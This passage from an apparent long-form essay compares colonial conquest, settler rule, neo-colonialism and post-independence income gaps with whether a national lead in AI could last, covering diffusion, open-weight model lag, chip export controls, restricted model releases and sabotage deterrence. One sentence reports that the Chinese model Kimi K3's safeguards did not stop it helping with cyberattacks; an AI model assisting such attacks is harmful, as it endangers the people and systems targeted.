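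By cautious estimates, at least 2 million people lived in what is now the United States before Europeans arrived, and the census of 1900 counted about 237,000 Native Americans. Smallpox, measles and other diseases new to the continent caused most of the deaths. Settlers and soldiers killed many others and drove survivors off the land that fed them, which made the epidemics deadlier. In 1838 the US army forced some 16,000 Cherokee out of the south-east, and about 4,000 of them died in camps or on the journey. California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, and settlers, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,000 Native people there in those years. In Tasmania, disease and war with British settlers left only a few hundred of several thousand Aboriginal people alive by 1835. Many historians call the killings in California and Tasmania genocide.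 Well into the twentieth century, governments in Canada and Australia were still taking Indigenous children from their families to make them give up their languages and customs.

Displacement also changed what the government needed from the people it had conquered. In India, officials could not collect the land tax without Indian headmen. In Nebraska or New South Wales, the government wanted land, and immigrants did the farming, policing and soldiering. A tax strike like the one in Bardoli would have cost it almost nothing. Slaveholders in the American South did depend on coerced labour, but mostly from Africans and their descendants.

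Where settlers did need Indigenous labour, Indigenous people had more bargaining power. Canada's fur traders relied on Native trappers and generally treated them as partners, but the farmers who came later wanted Native people gone. On the cattle stations of northern Australia, Aboriginal stockmen did much of the work for little or no pay. In 1966 about 200 Gurindji workers and their families walked off Wave Hill station, and nine years later the Australian government gave them title to part of the land.

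Settlers in Algeria, Kenya and Rhodesia also took land, but they needed the people they had taken it from to work it. Kenya's government taxed African households in cash, so that men had to find paid work, and made the men carry a registration card that employers signed. In Rhodesia, a 1930 law reserved about half the land for whites, whose farms and mines depended on African labour. Colonial rule lasted longer and ended more violently in these places because settlers had more to lose than visiting officials did. But the settlers did not have enough workers or soldiers of their own. By the late 1970s, most of Rhodesia's security forces were black, and the white minority gave up power after a war that had killed more than 20,000 people.

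South Africa's white government had a larger settler population and tried harder to escape this dependence. From 1970 it declared Africans citizens of ten "homelands", most of them poor and scattered, and between 1960 and the early 1980s it forced some 3.5 million people to move. It could take away Africans' citizenship, but mines and factories still needed their labour. Black trade unions won legal recognition in 1979, and in 1987 about 300,000 miners went on strike. By then foreign banks had stopped renewing the country's loans. The government began to negotiate in 1990, and adults of all races could vote in the 1994 election.

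Population numbers overlap with other causes, because settlers became the majority in places where the climate suited European farming and epidemics had already killed much of the Indigenous population. Māori became a minority but did not lose everything. They fought the British army through much of the 1860s, have had reserved seats in New Zealand's parliament since 1867, and have won compensation for some of the land they lost. But neither they nor any Indigenous people in the other three countries gained a sovereign state.

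### Empires without an ocean

Russia conquered most of Central Asia between 1865 and 1884, in the same decades as the scramble for Africa. It governed the region much as Europeans governed their African colonies, through a few officers and many local headmen. In 1916 the tsar ordered Central Asian men to do labour service behind the front. They rebelled, as villagers in French West Africa had done over recruitment the year before. Soldiers and armed settlers put down the revolt, and tens of thousands of people died, perhaps more than 100,000.

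Russian rule nevertheless lasted three decades longer than most European rule in Africa. The Soviet government divided the region into five republics, each with an official language and schools, and brought local people into the party that ran them. Soviet rule was also extremely violent. In Kazakhstan, the government seized herds and grain, causing a famine between 1930 and 1933 that killed about 1.5 million people, including more than a third of all Kazakhs. Russians and others moved in, and by 1959 Kazakhs were only 30 per cent of their republic's population.

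In *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, Jansen and Osterhammel prefer not to treat the Soviet collapse as another case of decolonization, although many people in the new states experienced it as liberation from Russia. They argue that the Communist Party bound local elites to Moscow far more closely than any overseas empire bound the elites of its colonies, and that local people held much more power in the Soviet republics than in those colonies. They add that the republics had little of the lasting foreign support that anticolonial movements in Africa enjoyed.

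The end of Soviet rule in Central Asia supports their caution. In March 1991, by official count, more than 90 per cent of voters in each of the five republics voted to keep a reformed union. Grants from Moscow covered a large part of several republics' budgets. That August, a coup by Communist hardliners in Moscow failed, and in December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus dissolved the union without consulting the Central Asians. In Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, the last Communist Party chief became the first president. Robinson's theory fits poorly here, because Moscow's collaborators were still cooperating when Soviet rule ended.

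Siberia stayed Russian. Cossacks, frontier soldiers in the tsar's service, crossed the Urals in the 1580s and reached the Pacific in 1639. At first they demanded tribute in furs, which they needed Native hunters to supply. Later, Russian peasants arrived in such numbers that Indigenous peoples made up only about 15 per cent of Siberia's population in 1897 and roughly 5 per cent by the end of Soviet rule.

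China is the best example in *Decolonization as Moment and Process* of an empire that changed form without disappearing. The Qing dynasty conquered Xinjiang in the 1750s, and its armies, helped by smallpox, destroyed most of the Dzungar people who had ruled the north. The Communists took control of the region in 1949 and settled demobilised soldiers on large state farms. Han Chinese, the country's majority, rose from about 6 per cent of Xinjiang's population in 1953 to 42 per cent in 2020, when Uyghurs made up 45 per cent. From 2017 the Chinese government detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, by most outside estimates. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies.

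Settlement does not explain why Chinese rule has lasted in Tibet. Chinese troops entered Tibet in 1950, after Tibetans had governed themselves for almost four decades, and crushed a large revolt in 1959. The United States armed Tibetan guerrillas for some years but ended its support when it sought better relations with Beijing. In 2020 Tibetans still made up 86 per cent of the population of the Tibet Autonomous Region, which covers about half of the Tibetan plateau. But China has nearly 390 people for every inhabitant of that region, so it can send as many soldiers as it wants. It also pays about nine-tenths of the regional government's budget.

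### Distance, law and elections

Several common explanations for why some conquests lasted fail on a handful of cases.

| Territory | Across the sea | Immigrant majority | Legally part of the ruling state | Free elections in the ruling state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Ireland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Independent 1922 |
| Algeria | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Independent 1962 |
| Angola | Yes | No | Yes, from 1951 | No | Independent 1975 |
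| Uzbekistan | No | No | Yes | Partly, from 1989 | Independent 1991 |
| Hawaii | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of the United States |
| Siberia | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Part of Russia |
| Tibet | No | No | Yes | No | Part of China |

Distance in kilometres explains very little. Algiers is about 750 kilometres from Marseille, while Tashkent is about 2,800 from Moscow, and Hawaii is farther than that from California. The sea may still matter, because France could leave Algeria without endangering its own territory, whereas a government that gives up a neighbouring region acquires a new border to defend. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since contiguous empires also tended not to have free elections.

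Legal incorporation did not preserve French rule in Algeria or Portuguese rule in Angola, but it lasted in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Réunion and French Guiana, which became French departments in 1946. Their combined population was well under a million, small enough that France could grant them the equality it refused to much larger populations in Africa.

Soviet legal categories affected who became independent. The constitution gave the 15 union republics a right to secede, which the smaller "autonomous" republics inside them did not have. All 15 became independent states in 1991. Chechnya, an autonomous republic within Russia, also declared independence that year, but no major government recognised it. Russia fought two wars to take it back, and tens of thousands of civilians died.

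Rulers who did not face free elections could keep their conquests longer, as Portugal and the Soviet Union did and China still does. But American and Australian voters have never threatened the conquests that created their countries. Elections endanger a conqueror's rule when the conquered people are numerous enough to win, or when a war to hold them down demands more sacrifice than voters will accept. Native Hawaiians have full voting rights but are a minority in their own islands.

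The United Nations also largely limited its decolonization rules to overseas colonies. In the 1950s Belgium, which still ruled the Congo, argued that the UN Charter's duties towards non-self-governing peoples should also cover Indigenous peoples inside independent states. Belgium had an obvious motive, because many of its critics had such peoples within their borders, and those critics rejected the idea. On 15 December 1960, the day after Resolution 1514, the General Assembly adopted a test under which a territory normally counted as non-self-governing only if it was "geographically separate" from the country that ran it and ethnically or culturally distinct. Lawyers call this the "salt-water" rule. It gave Angolans a claim under the Charter that Uzbeks, Tibetans and the Cherokee did not have.

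The rule affected who received votes, money and weapons, but it did not decide the outcome. In 1961 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that mentioned the Tibetans' right to self-determination, but nothing followed. Morocco and Indonesia seized neighbouring colonies in 1975 as Spain and Portugal left, and the UN accepted neither annexation. East Timor won independence from Indonesia in 2002, after an occupation that killed at least 100,000 people. Morocco still holds most of Western Sahara, where it has settled many of its own citizens.

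Relative population fits the cases better. In 1913 British India had more than six inhabitants for every person in Britain, and the French Empire also came to have more people than France. By contrast, Xinjiang has less than 2 per cent of China's population, and the Tibet Autonomous Region has about a quarter of 1 per cent. A country with such a large majority can send its own officials, soldiers and workers, and can keep governing if local people refuse to help. Soviet Central Asia falls in between, with 17 per cent of the Soviet population in 1989. These few cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can rule out a simple explanation more easily than prove another.

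### Control without colonies

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that Victorian Britain preferred informal empire and annexed territory mainly where informal control failed. On this view, a map of the colonies shows only part of an empire's power, and giving up a colony does not necessarily mean giving up control of it.

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, made that charge in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), arguing that a state could have every outward sign of sovereignty while foreigners directed its economy and, through that, its policy. He thought this worse than colonial rule in one respect, because the foreign power no longer had to answer for what happened. Ghana's experience gave his argument some support. To build a dam on the Volta river, his government had to promise an American-owned aluminium smelter very cheap electricity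 for decades, and the smelter used imported material even though Ghana had the ore.

His theory gives too little weight to what independence changed. A sovereign government could expel a foreign company, and many did. Indonesia took over Dutch businesses in 1957 and 1958, despite the guarantees it had given at independence, and in 1967 the Congo nationalised the Belgian company that mined its copper. A sovereign government could also look for another patron, which a colonial governor would never have allowed. In *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, Jansen and Osterhammel accept that many states could not defend their territory alone and that some could not fund themselves without foreign transfers, but they still distinguish this dependence from the open subordination of a colony.

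France kept more control than any other former colonial power in Africa. Fourteen African states use the CFA franc, a currency that France introduced in 1945. The French treasury guarantees that they can exchange it at a fixed rate, formerly for French francs and now for euros. In return, their central banks had to keep part of their foreign reserves in Paris, for many years half or more, and French officials sat on the banks' boards. The arrangement has kept inflation low, but no member can devalue the currency alone when its exports become too expensive. In January 1994, under pressure from France and the International Monetary Fund, African leaders halved the currency's value overnight, although most had opposed the change. In 2021 the West African members stopped keeping reserves in Paris but retained the fixed rate.

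Countries could refuse these ties, but refusing had consequences. When Guinea voted for immediate independence in 1958, France withdrew its officials and aid within weeks, and some of the officials took files and equipment with them. Mali created its own currency in 1962 but later accepted French support for it and returned to the CFA franc in 1984.

French troops protected friendly presidents in France's former colonies. In February 1964 officers in Gabon overthrew President Léon M'ba, and French paratroopers put him back in office within two days. France intervened dozens of times over the following decades. This was the same bargain Robinson described, except that the local partner now led a state with a seat at the UN. The president got protection from his own army, and France got bases, votes and access to oil and uranium for much less than a colonial administration would have cost.

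Those partners eventually found other options too. French forces drove jihadist fighters out of northern Mali's towns in 2013 and stayed to fight an insurgency, but failed to contain it. After two coups, Mali's officers hired Russian mercenaries, and the last French soldiers left in August 2022. Burkina Faso, Niger and Chad also sent French troops away, and in July 2025 France handed over its last base in Senegal. In much of the region, France's military influence after independence had lasted about as long as its colonial rule.

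### Incomes since 1820

The income gap outlasted formal rule almost everywhere, and in many places it grew. The rounded figures below come from the Maddison Project, an international group of economic historians that estimates income per person in past centuries. They are in 2011 dollars, adjusted for differences in local prices, and use 1960 rather than 1950 because Korea was at war in 1950.

| Income per person | 1820 | 1913 | 1960 | 2018 |
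|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,300 | 8,200 | 13,800 | 38,100 |
| India | 900 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 6,800 |
| South Korea | 800 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 37,900 |
| Ghana | – | 1,200 | 2,200 | 4,300 |

The early figures are rough. Bolt and van Zanden, who maintain the database, call pre-1950 estimates for sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa highly speculative. They also warn, in notes accompanying Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, that no country had official statistics fully covering its output before 1900. Economic historians often estimate output from wages and the size of towns instead.

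The average Briton had nearly four times the income of the average Indian in 1820, about eight times in 1913 and eleven times in 1950, three years after independence. The ratio rose to about fourteen in 1973, then fell below six by 2018 because India's economy had grown quickly since the 1980s. India's income per person in 2024 was still less than a fifth of Britain's, at $9,818 in 2021 dollars, according to the World Bank's *GDP per capita, PPP*.

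South Korea had been a Japanese colony until 1945, and around 1960 it was no richer than Ghana. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Ghana* gives about $175 a head for that year in the money of the time, and the equivalent World Bank figure for South Korea is about $158. Whether a poorer country catches up depends on the difference between two growth rates:

income ratio after *t* years = ratio at the start × ((1 + *g*ᵣ) ÷ (1 + *g*ₚ))ᵗ

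Here *g*ᵣ is the richer country's yearly growth in income per person and *g*ₚ is the poorer country's. Britain's income per person grew by about 1.8 per cent a year between 1960 and 2018. South Korea's grew by 5.7 per cent, which closed a ninefold gap. Ghana's grew by 1.2 per cent, so Britain's income per person rose from about 6 times Ghana's to 9 times, even though Ghanaians became nearly twice as rich on average.

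Economists usually credit South Korea's growth to land reform, mass schooling, a government that pushed companies to export, and American aid and protection. Taiwan, another former Japanese colony, and Singapore, a former British one, also caught up. China, once part of Britain's informal empire, has closed much of the gap, but most former colonies have not. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden's *GDP per capita since 1820* (2014) puts the richest countries at about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. Our World in Data now puts the ratio at more than fifty. These figures compare extremes, so they exaggerate the gap between typical countries, but they contain no evidence that sovereignty closed the gap by itself.

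Britain's lead over India was larger when it left than when its empire was at its height, so a widening power gap did not preserve colonial rule. By 1991, foreign rule over large populations whose labour and obedience the ruler needed had ended almost everywhere, usually within a century or so of industrial conquest. Conquest has lasted where settlers replaced the inhabitants, or where the ruling country was so much more populous that it could manage without the inhabitants' help. Inequality has often outlasted the rule that produced it. In 2017, 23 years after white rule ended in South Africa, white people made up about 8 per cent of the population and held 72 per cent of the farmland owned by individuals.

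## Would a lead in AI spread as industrial technology did?

South Korea caught up with Britain in about sixty years, largely by adopting technology that other countries had developed. *Technological diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its developers to others through trade, copying or theft. It brought rifles to the Rif and cotton mills to Bombay, but it was slow, and most colonies became independent long before their incomes came near those of the countries that ruled them. A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to withstand diffusion to last.

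American companies build the most capable AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Chinese companies are some months behind, and most other countries use models from these two groups. That gap is far shorter than the two centuries or so between the flintlock musket and the Maxim gun, but how much it matters depends on how fast the leader is advancing. Some researchers think AI could make economies grow far faster than they ever have. Their arguments mostly concern *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. No existing system meets that definition.

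### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country might gain a *decisive strategic advantage* without attacking anybody, by growing until everyone else's output is tiny by comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Davidson calls his argument speculative and tentative.

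Ordinary growth can leave relative sizes unchanged. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow by 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI could change this because a country could then turn output into labour. It would spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would produce more, and it could spend the extra output on still more chips and robots. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

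*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years, and *k* sets the speed. The equation makes the yearly growth rate equal to *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Here are two countries with *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 1 and 0.5:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
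| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

By year 90 the larger country is growing by 10 per cent a year, while the smaller one is still growing by less than 1 per cent. At year 100 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so the equation applies only until shortages of energy, land or materials slow growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

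The industrial revolution gives little support to the idea that a country's growth depends on the size of its own economy, since Britain's was much smaller than China's or India's in 1700. Davidson partly explains this by noting that countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc should matter more than the size of the country. If the United States produced 25 per cent of world output and refused to trade, the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world on its own only if it starts with more than half of world output.

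He thinks the United States might reach that share. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 per cent to about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold, so the comparison only works if the rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now about 25 to 75, and multiplying it by eight gives 200 to 75, which is a share of 73 per cent.

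The comparison with Britain is generous to Davidson's argument, because Britain's share of world output grew slowly and much of the growth came before the steam engine. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that share at roughly 1 per cent in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, an eightfold rise over nearly four centuries. By 1914 Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people while producing less than a tenth of its output. A country can therefore conquer large parts of the world without producing most of its output, but most of Davidson's argument leaves military force aside.

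The leader would also need things it cannot make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover quickly. It could use the prospect of that recovery to bargain for trade on terms that kept it ahead, or it could reduce its trade gradually.

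A group of allies could do the same, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But its members would have reason to fear a later split, because if 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together.

### Copying the leader

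Davidson's main doubt is about the spread of technology, since others can copy what the leader has to discover. When the American company OpenAI announced its model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to work on an answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. When a company sells access to its model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Someone who obtains a chip or a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

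The leading country's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Suppose American AI can design a much better robot, but most of the world's factories and skilled workers are abroad. An American AI company could earn a great deal by teaching workers in a German factory to build it. The first robots would then be in Germany, and the German government could tax what they produced. If several American companies competed for the business, the German factory might keep most of the profit.

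To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, and Chinese companies might then take those customers. Davidson therefore thinks one country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind, or if a small group seized control of the leading country.

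A critic has replied to Davidson that technology spreads only as fast as people can learn to copy it. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, an engineer elsewhere who bought its newest machine would still need months to work out how to build one, and by then the machine would be obsolete. Secrets would also leak less. Thousands of employees now know how their companies' models work, and they can change jobs, talk or take bribes. If AI systems did all the research in a data centre, hardly any human would know anything worth stealing, and a leader with better AI could defend its computers better.

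Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too. If AI can design a machine from nothing a hundred times faster, it should also speed up the easier work of designing one with a sample to study. Davidson and the critic are partly describing different cases, because the critic imagines a leader with AI that nobody else can match for months or years. In either case, automated research would probably reduce theft and careless talk, but it would not stop technology from spreading through sales, which Davidson thinks matters more.

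### A lag in time is not a fixed gap in power

Followers can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further and further behind in power. If a follower reaches the leader's present output after a given lag, and the leader keeps growing at a steady rate:

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lag ÷ time the leader takes to double)

| Lag | Leader's growth | Ratio of outputs |
|---|---|---|
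| 50 years | 2 per cent a year (doubles in 35 years) | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 18 per cent a year | 5.2 |
| 4 months | doubles every year | 1.26 |
| 4 months | doubles every month | 16 |

If output doubled every month, a country four months behind the leader would be at a greater relative disadvantage than one fifty years behind in the twentieth century. The same four months would hardly matter if output doubled every year, which would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown. Davidson estimates that machines and factories would take about a year to double soon after AGI, although he thinks much more advanced technology could eventually cut this to weeks. On his estimate, a lag of a few months would be only a modest disadvantage at first.

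Output is also a poor guide to military strength. At Omdurman, rifles and machine guns gave one side an advantage far greater than the difference in income per person. A small lead in output could matter a great deal if it came with a weapon the other side could not counter.

Poorer countries may face a lag of years, since they need machines, electricity and skilled managers to make much use of AI. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines this case, starting with a comparison of Mali and Britain. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Industrial technology reached Mali so slowly that the gap grew fivefold.

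In its model, machines take over a growing share of tasks in rich economies for 15 years, until these economies are growing by 18 per cent a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in developing countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI without the delay. These countries still grow richer, and at a faster rate than before.

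The delay has several causes. Poor countries do less of the office work that AI will probably automate first, they pay higher interest on money borrowed for machines, and their low wages make automation less worthwhile. If a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, the worker costs $2,000, so the same robot loses $48,000. A poor country therefore has to wait until machines become cheaper:

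lag = time in which machine costs halve × log₂(the country's cost disadvantage)

If machines are a tenth as attractive in a poor country as in a rich one and their cost halves every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂10, or about ten years. Past technologies give this figure some support. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

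The 18 per cent growth rate is the weakest part, because it requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. Coefficient Giving itself cites a scenario of rapid AI progress in which experts forecast growth of about 5 per cent a year by 2050. At that rate a ten-year lag would mean a ratio of only 1.6. If AI automated office work but not physical work, poor countries might even gain from having many young workers.

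Afterwards, the gap could stay the same, keep growing, or close because growth slows in rich countries or speeds up in poor ones. Among former colonies, South Korea caught up while Ghana fell further behind.

### How far behind are the followers now?

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Developers keep closed models on their own computers or those of their partners. How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of how fast AI spreads.

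In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the leading models on average since January, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap had widened slightly from about three months the previous October, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

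Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on hacking skills, which are closer to military power. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in July 2026 two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, did much worse than the leading American models in a joint British and American test. The test used 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 still did better than the best earlier open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

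The measured lag between closed and open-weight models depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures how long open-weight models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. For example, OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions.

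The figure from private tests is probably more accurate, since developers can train on public questions, even by accident. It may be slightly too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work less well. The lag has grown since January 2025 on both sets of tests.

The lag also differs between open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and the American model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

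All these figures are between three and ten months, which is very fast by the standards of industrial technology. The Kalashnikov, for example, took more than a decade to reach most liberation movements. But the figures compare only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that it has not released. Even a government that downloads a good model may be able to run only a few copies.

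### Chips and closed doors

The number of copies of an AI model a country can run depends on its chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Two countries with identical models would still be very unequal if one could run 16 times as many copies to design weapons or search for flaws in the other's computers.

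The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies rented computing power in other Asian countries instead. In 2026 the US government tightened its rules on these rentals too, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its next models (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). American companies have also made their models harder to distill. The article estimates that these measures together could cause a lag of up to nine months. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

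Export controls on advanced chips resemble the 1890 ban on selling modern rifles in much of Africa, which worked only as long as the states that made rifles supported it. The chip controls have an advantage, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than could make rifles in 1890. But the country they target has a large electronics industry and is trying to replace those suppliers. Chip controls also do not remove access to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

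Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety only as much as their lead over China allows. American officials have not settled how large a lead they want. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit target is as large a lead as possible.

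Companies and governments can also limit who uses a finished model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026 to a selected group that at first included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to give more users access, the US government objected, citing security and limited computing power. Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that by late May a few American firms had used the model for two months before anyone else could. A later executive order gave the US government up to 30 days of exclusive access to new frontier models. The government also used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic and effectively cut off foreign access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

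Restricted release is the clearest evidence so far that a government could make the effort Davidson describes, but the evidence is still modest. The delays have lasted weeks or months, the stated reasons were mainly about security, and American companies still want foreign customers. By late 2026 a newer version of Fable was generally available and led the public rankings, while the best Chinese model was well behind.

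### Countries left at the margin

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, discusses whether AI will widen the gap between countries as industry once did. Historians call the period in which industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world the "Great Divergence". The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three months later, repeats the comparison and describes American "global supremacy" in AI as a goal.

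The council cites estimates that AI will raise output by between about 1 per cent and more than 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. Even a country that gained nothing while others gained 45 per cent would fall behind by a factor of only 1.45, whereas Britain's income per person was about eleven times India's in 1950. But these estimates assume that AI will replace only part of human labour, and the council mostly leaves AGI aside. It notes that one economic model predicts growth of 45 per cent a year if AI could do every human task.

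The figures on who leads depend on what one measures:

- The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's large clusters.
- Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, which relies more on public money.
- Only seven countries had a model among the best 200, and the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States.
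- Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 per cent.

AI use has therefore spread widely among countries with reliable electricity and internet access, but the ability to build the best models has hardly spread. If output doubled every year, the leader would produce 1.9 times as much as a country 11 months behind, which is Israel's lag. If output doubled every month, the leader would produce about 2,000 times as much.

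Leicht worries most about middle powers such as Germany and Japan, which are rich but have no frontier AI company. Their economies would probably keep growing, and their people might live better than they do now. But these countries would have less and less to offer the leading countries and less and less influence over them. He thinks protecting weak domestic AI companies from foreign competition would make this worse, because firms that had to use inferior AI would then need protection too.

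He points out that South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later competed successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. A middle power would be trying to catch up with countries that were speeding up.

These countries still have things to bargain with. The leading companies need sites and electricity for data centres, so a government could offer both in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips require. Japan and Germany have factories and skilled workers, and India produces medicines on a large scale. Leicht concedes that no such advantage lasts forever. These advantages would last longest if AI were slow to learn physical work, and how long that will take is also the main uncertainty in Coefficient Giving's forecast.

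### Rivals who could resist

A country falling behind could try to defend itself or stop the leader by force. Most societies that industrial states conquered before 1914 could not threaten the conqueror at home. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and several can hit a distant enemy's cities. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet the United States could not invade it without risking millions of deaths.

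AI might weaken this protection by finding missile submarines and mobile launchers or improving defences against missiles. But an attacker would need to destroy nearly every warhead at the first attempt, and it could not test its plan beforehand. Nuclear weapons are therefore likely to deter an invasion for some time, even if the attacker has a large lead in AI. They do much less to stop another country from growing faster, because few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over growth, even if they would believe one over an invasion. About 185 countries have no nuclear weapons, though some have a nuclear-armed ally.

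Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model, and if these failed, it could bomb data centres. If every major power expects this, none gains by racing ahead. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

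Sabotage could matter a lot if growth were very fast. If output doubled every month, an attack that delayed the leader by four months would cancel a sixteenfold advantage. But a rival has to know when to attack. It can see a large data centre by satellite, but it may not notice a software improvement that makes existing chips far more productive. The leader could also spread its work over many sites, or retaliate.

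Stronger countries carried out most past sabotage of weapons programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The computer worm Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. A weaker country that bombed American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a nuclear power, so it might accept falling behind instead.

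Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor much ability to sabotage a rival might rely on cheap weapons, most obviously small drones, as colonial insurgents relied on rifles. A pilot can steer a drone costing about $500 into a tank worth several million. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and by most estimates drones have caused well over half of recent casualties at the front. They have inflicted very heavy losses on Russia's larger army when it tries to advance. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries near Russian air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them.

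But Russia adapted by guiding drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, and it sent tens of thousands of long-range drones against Ukraine in 2025.

In Myanmar's civil war, the weaker side lost its early advantage in drones. Rebels used converted commercial drones to bomb army posts, which helped them capture large areas in late 2023. The army then bought its own drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China. In October 2025 the army retook the town of Kyaukme in about three weeks, while the rebels had needed months to capture it the year before. China had also put pressure on the rebels and restricted their supplies, so drones explain only part of the change.

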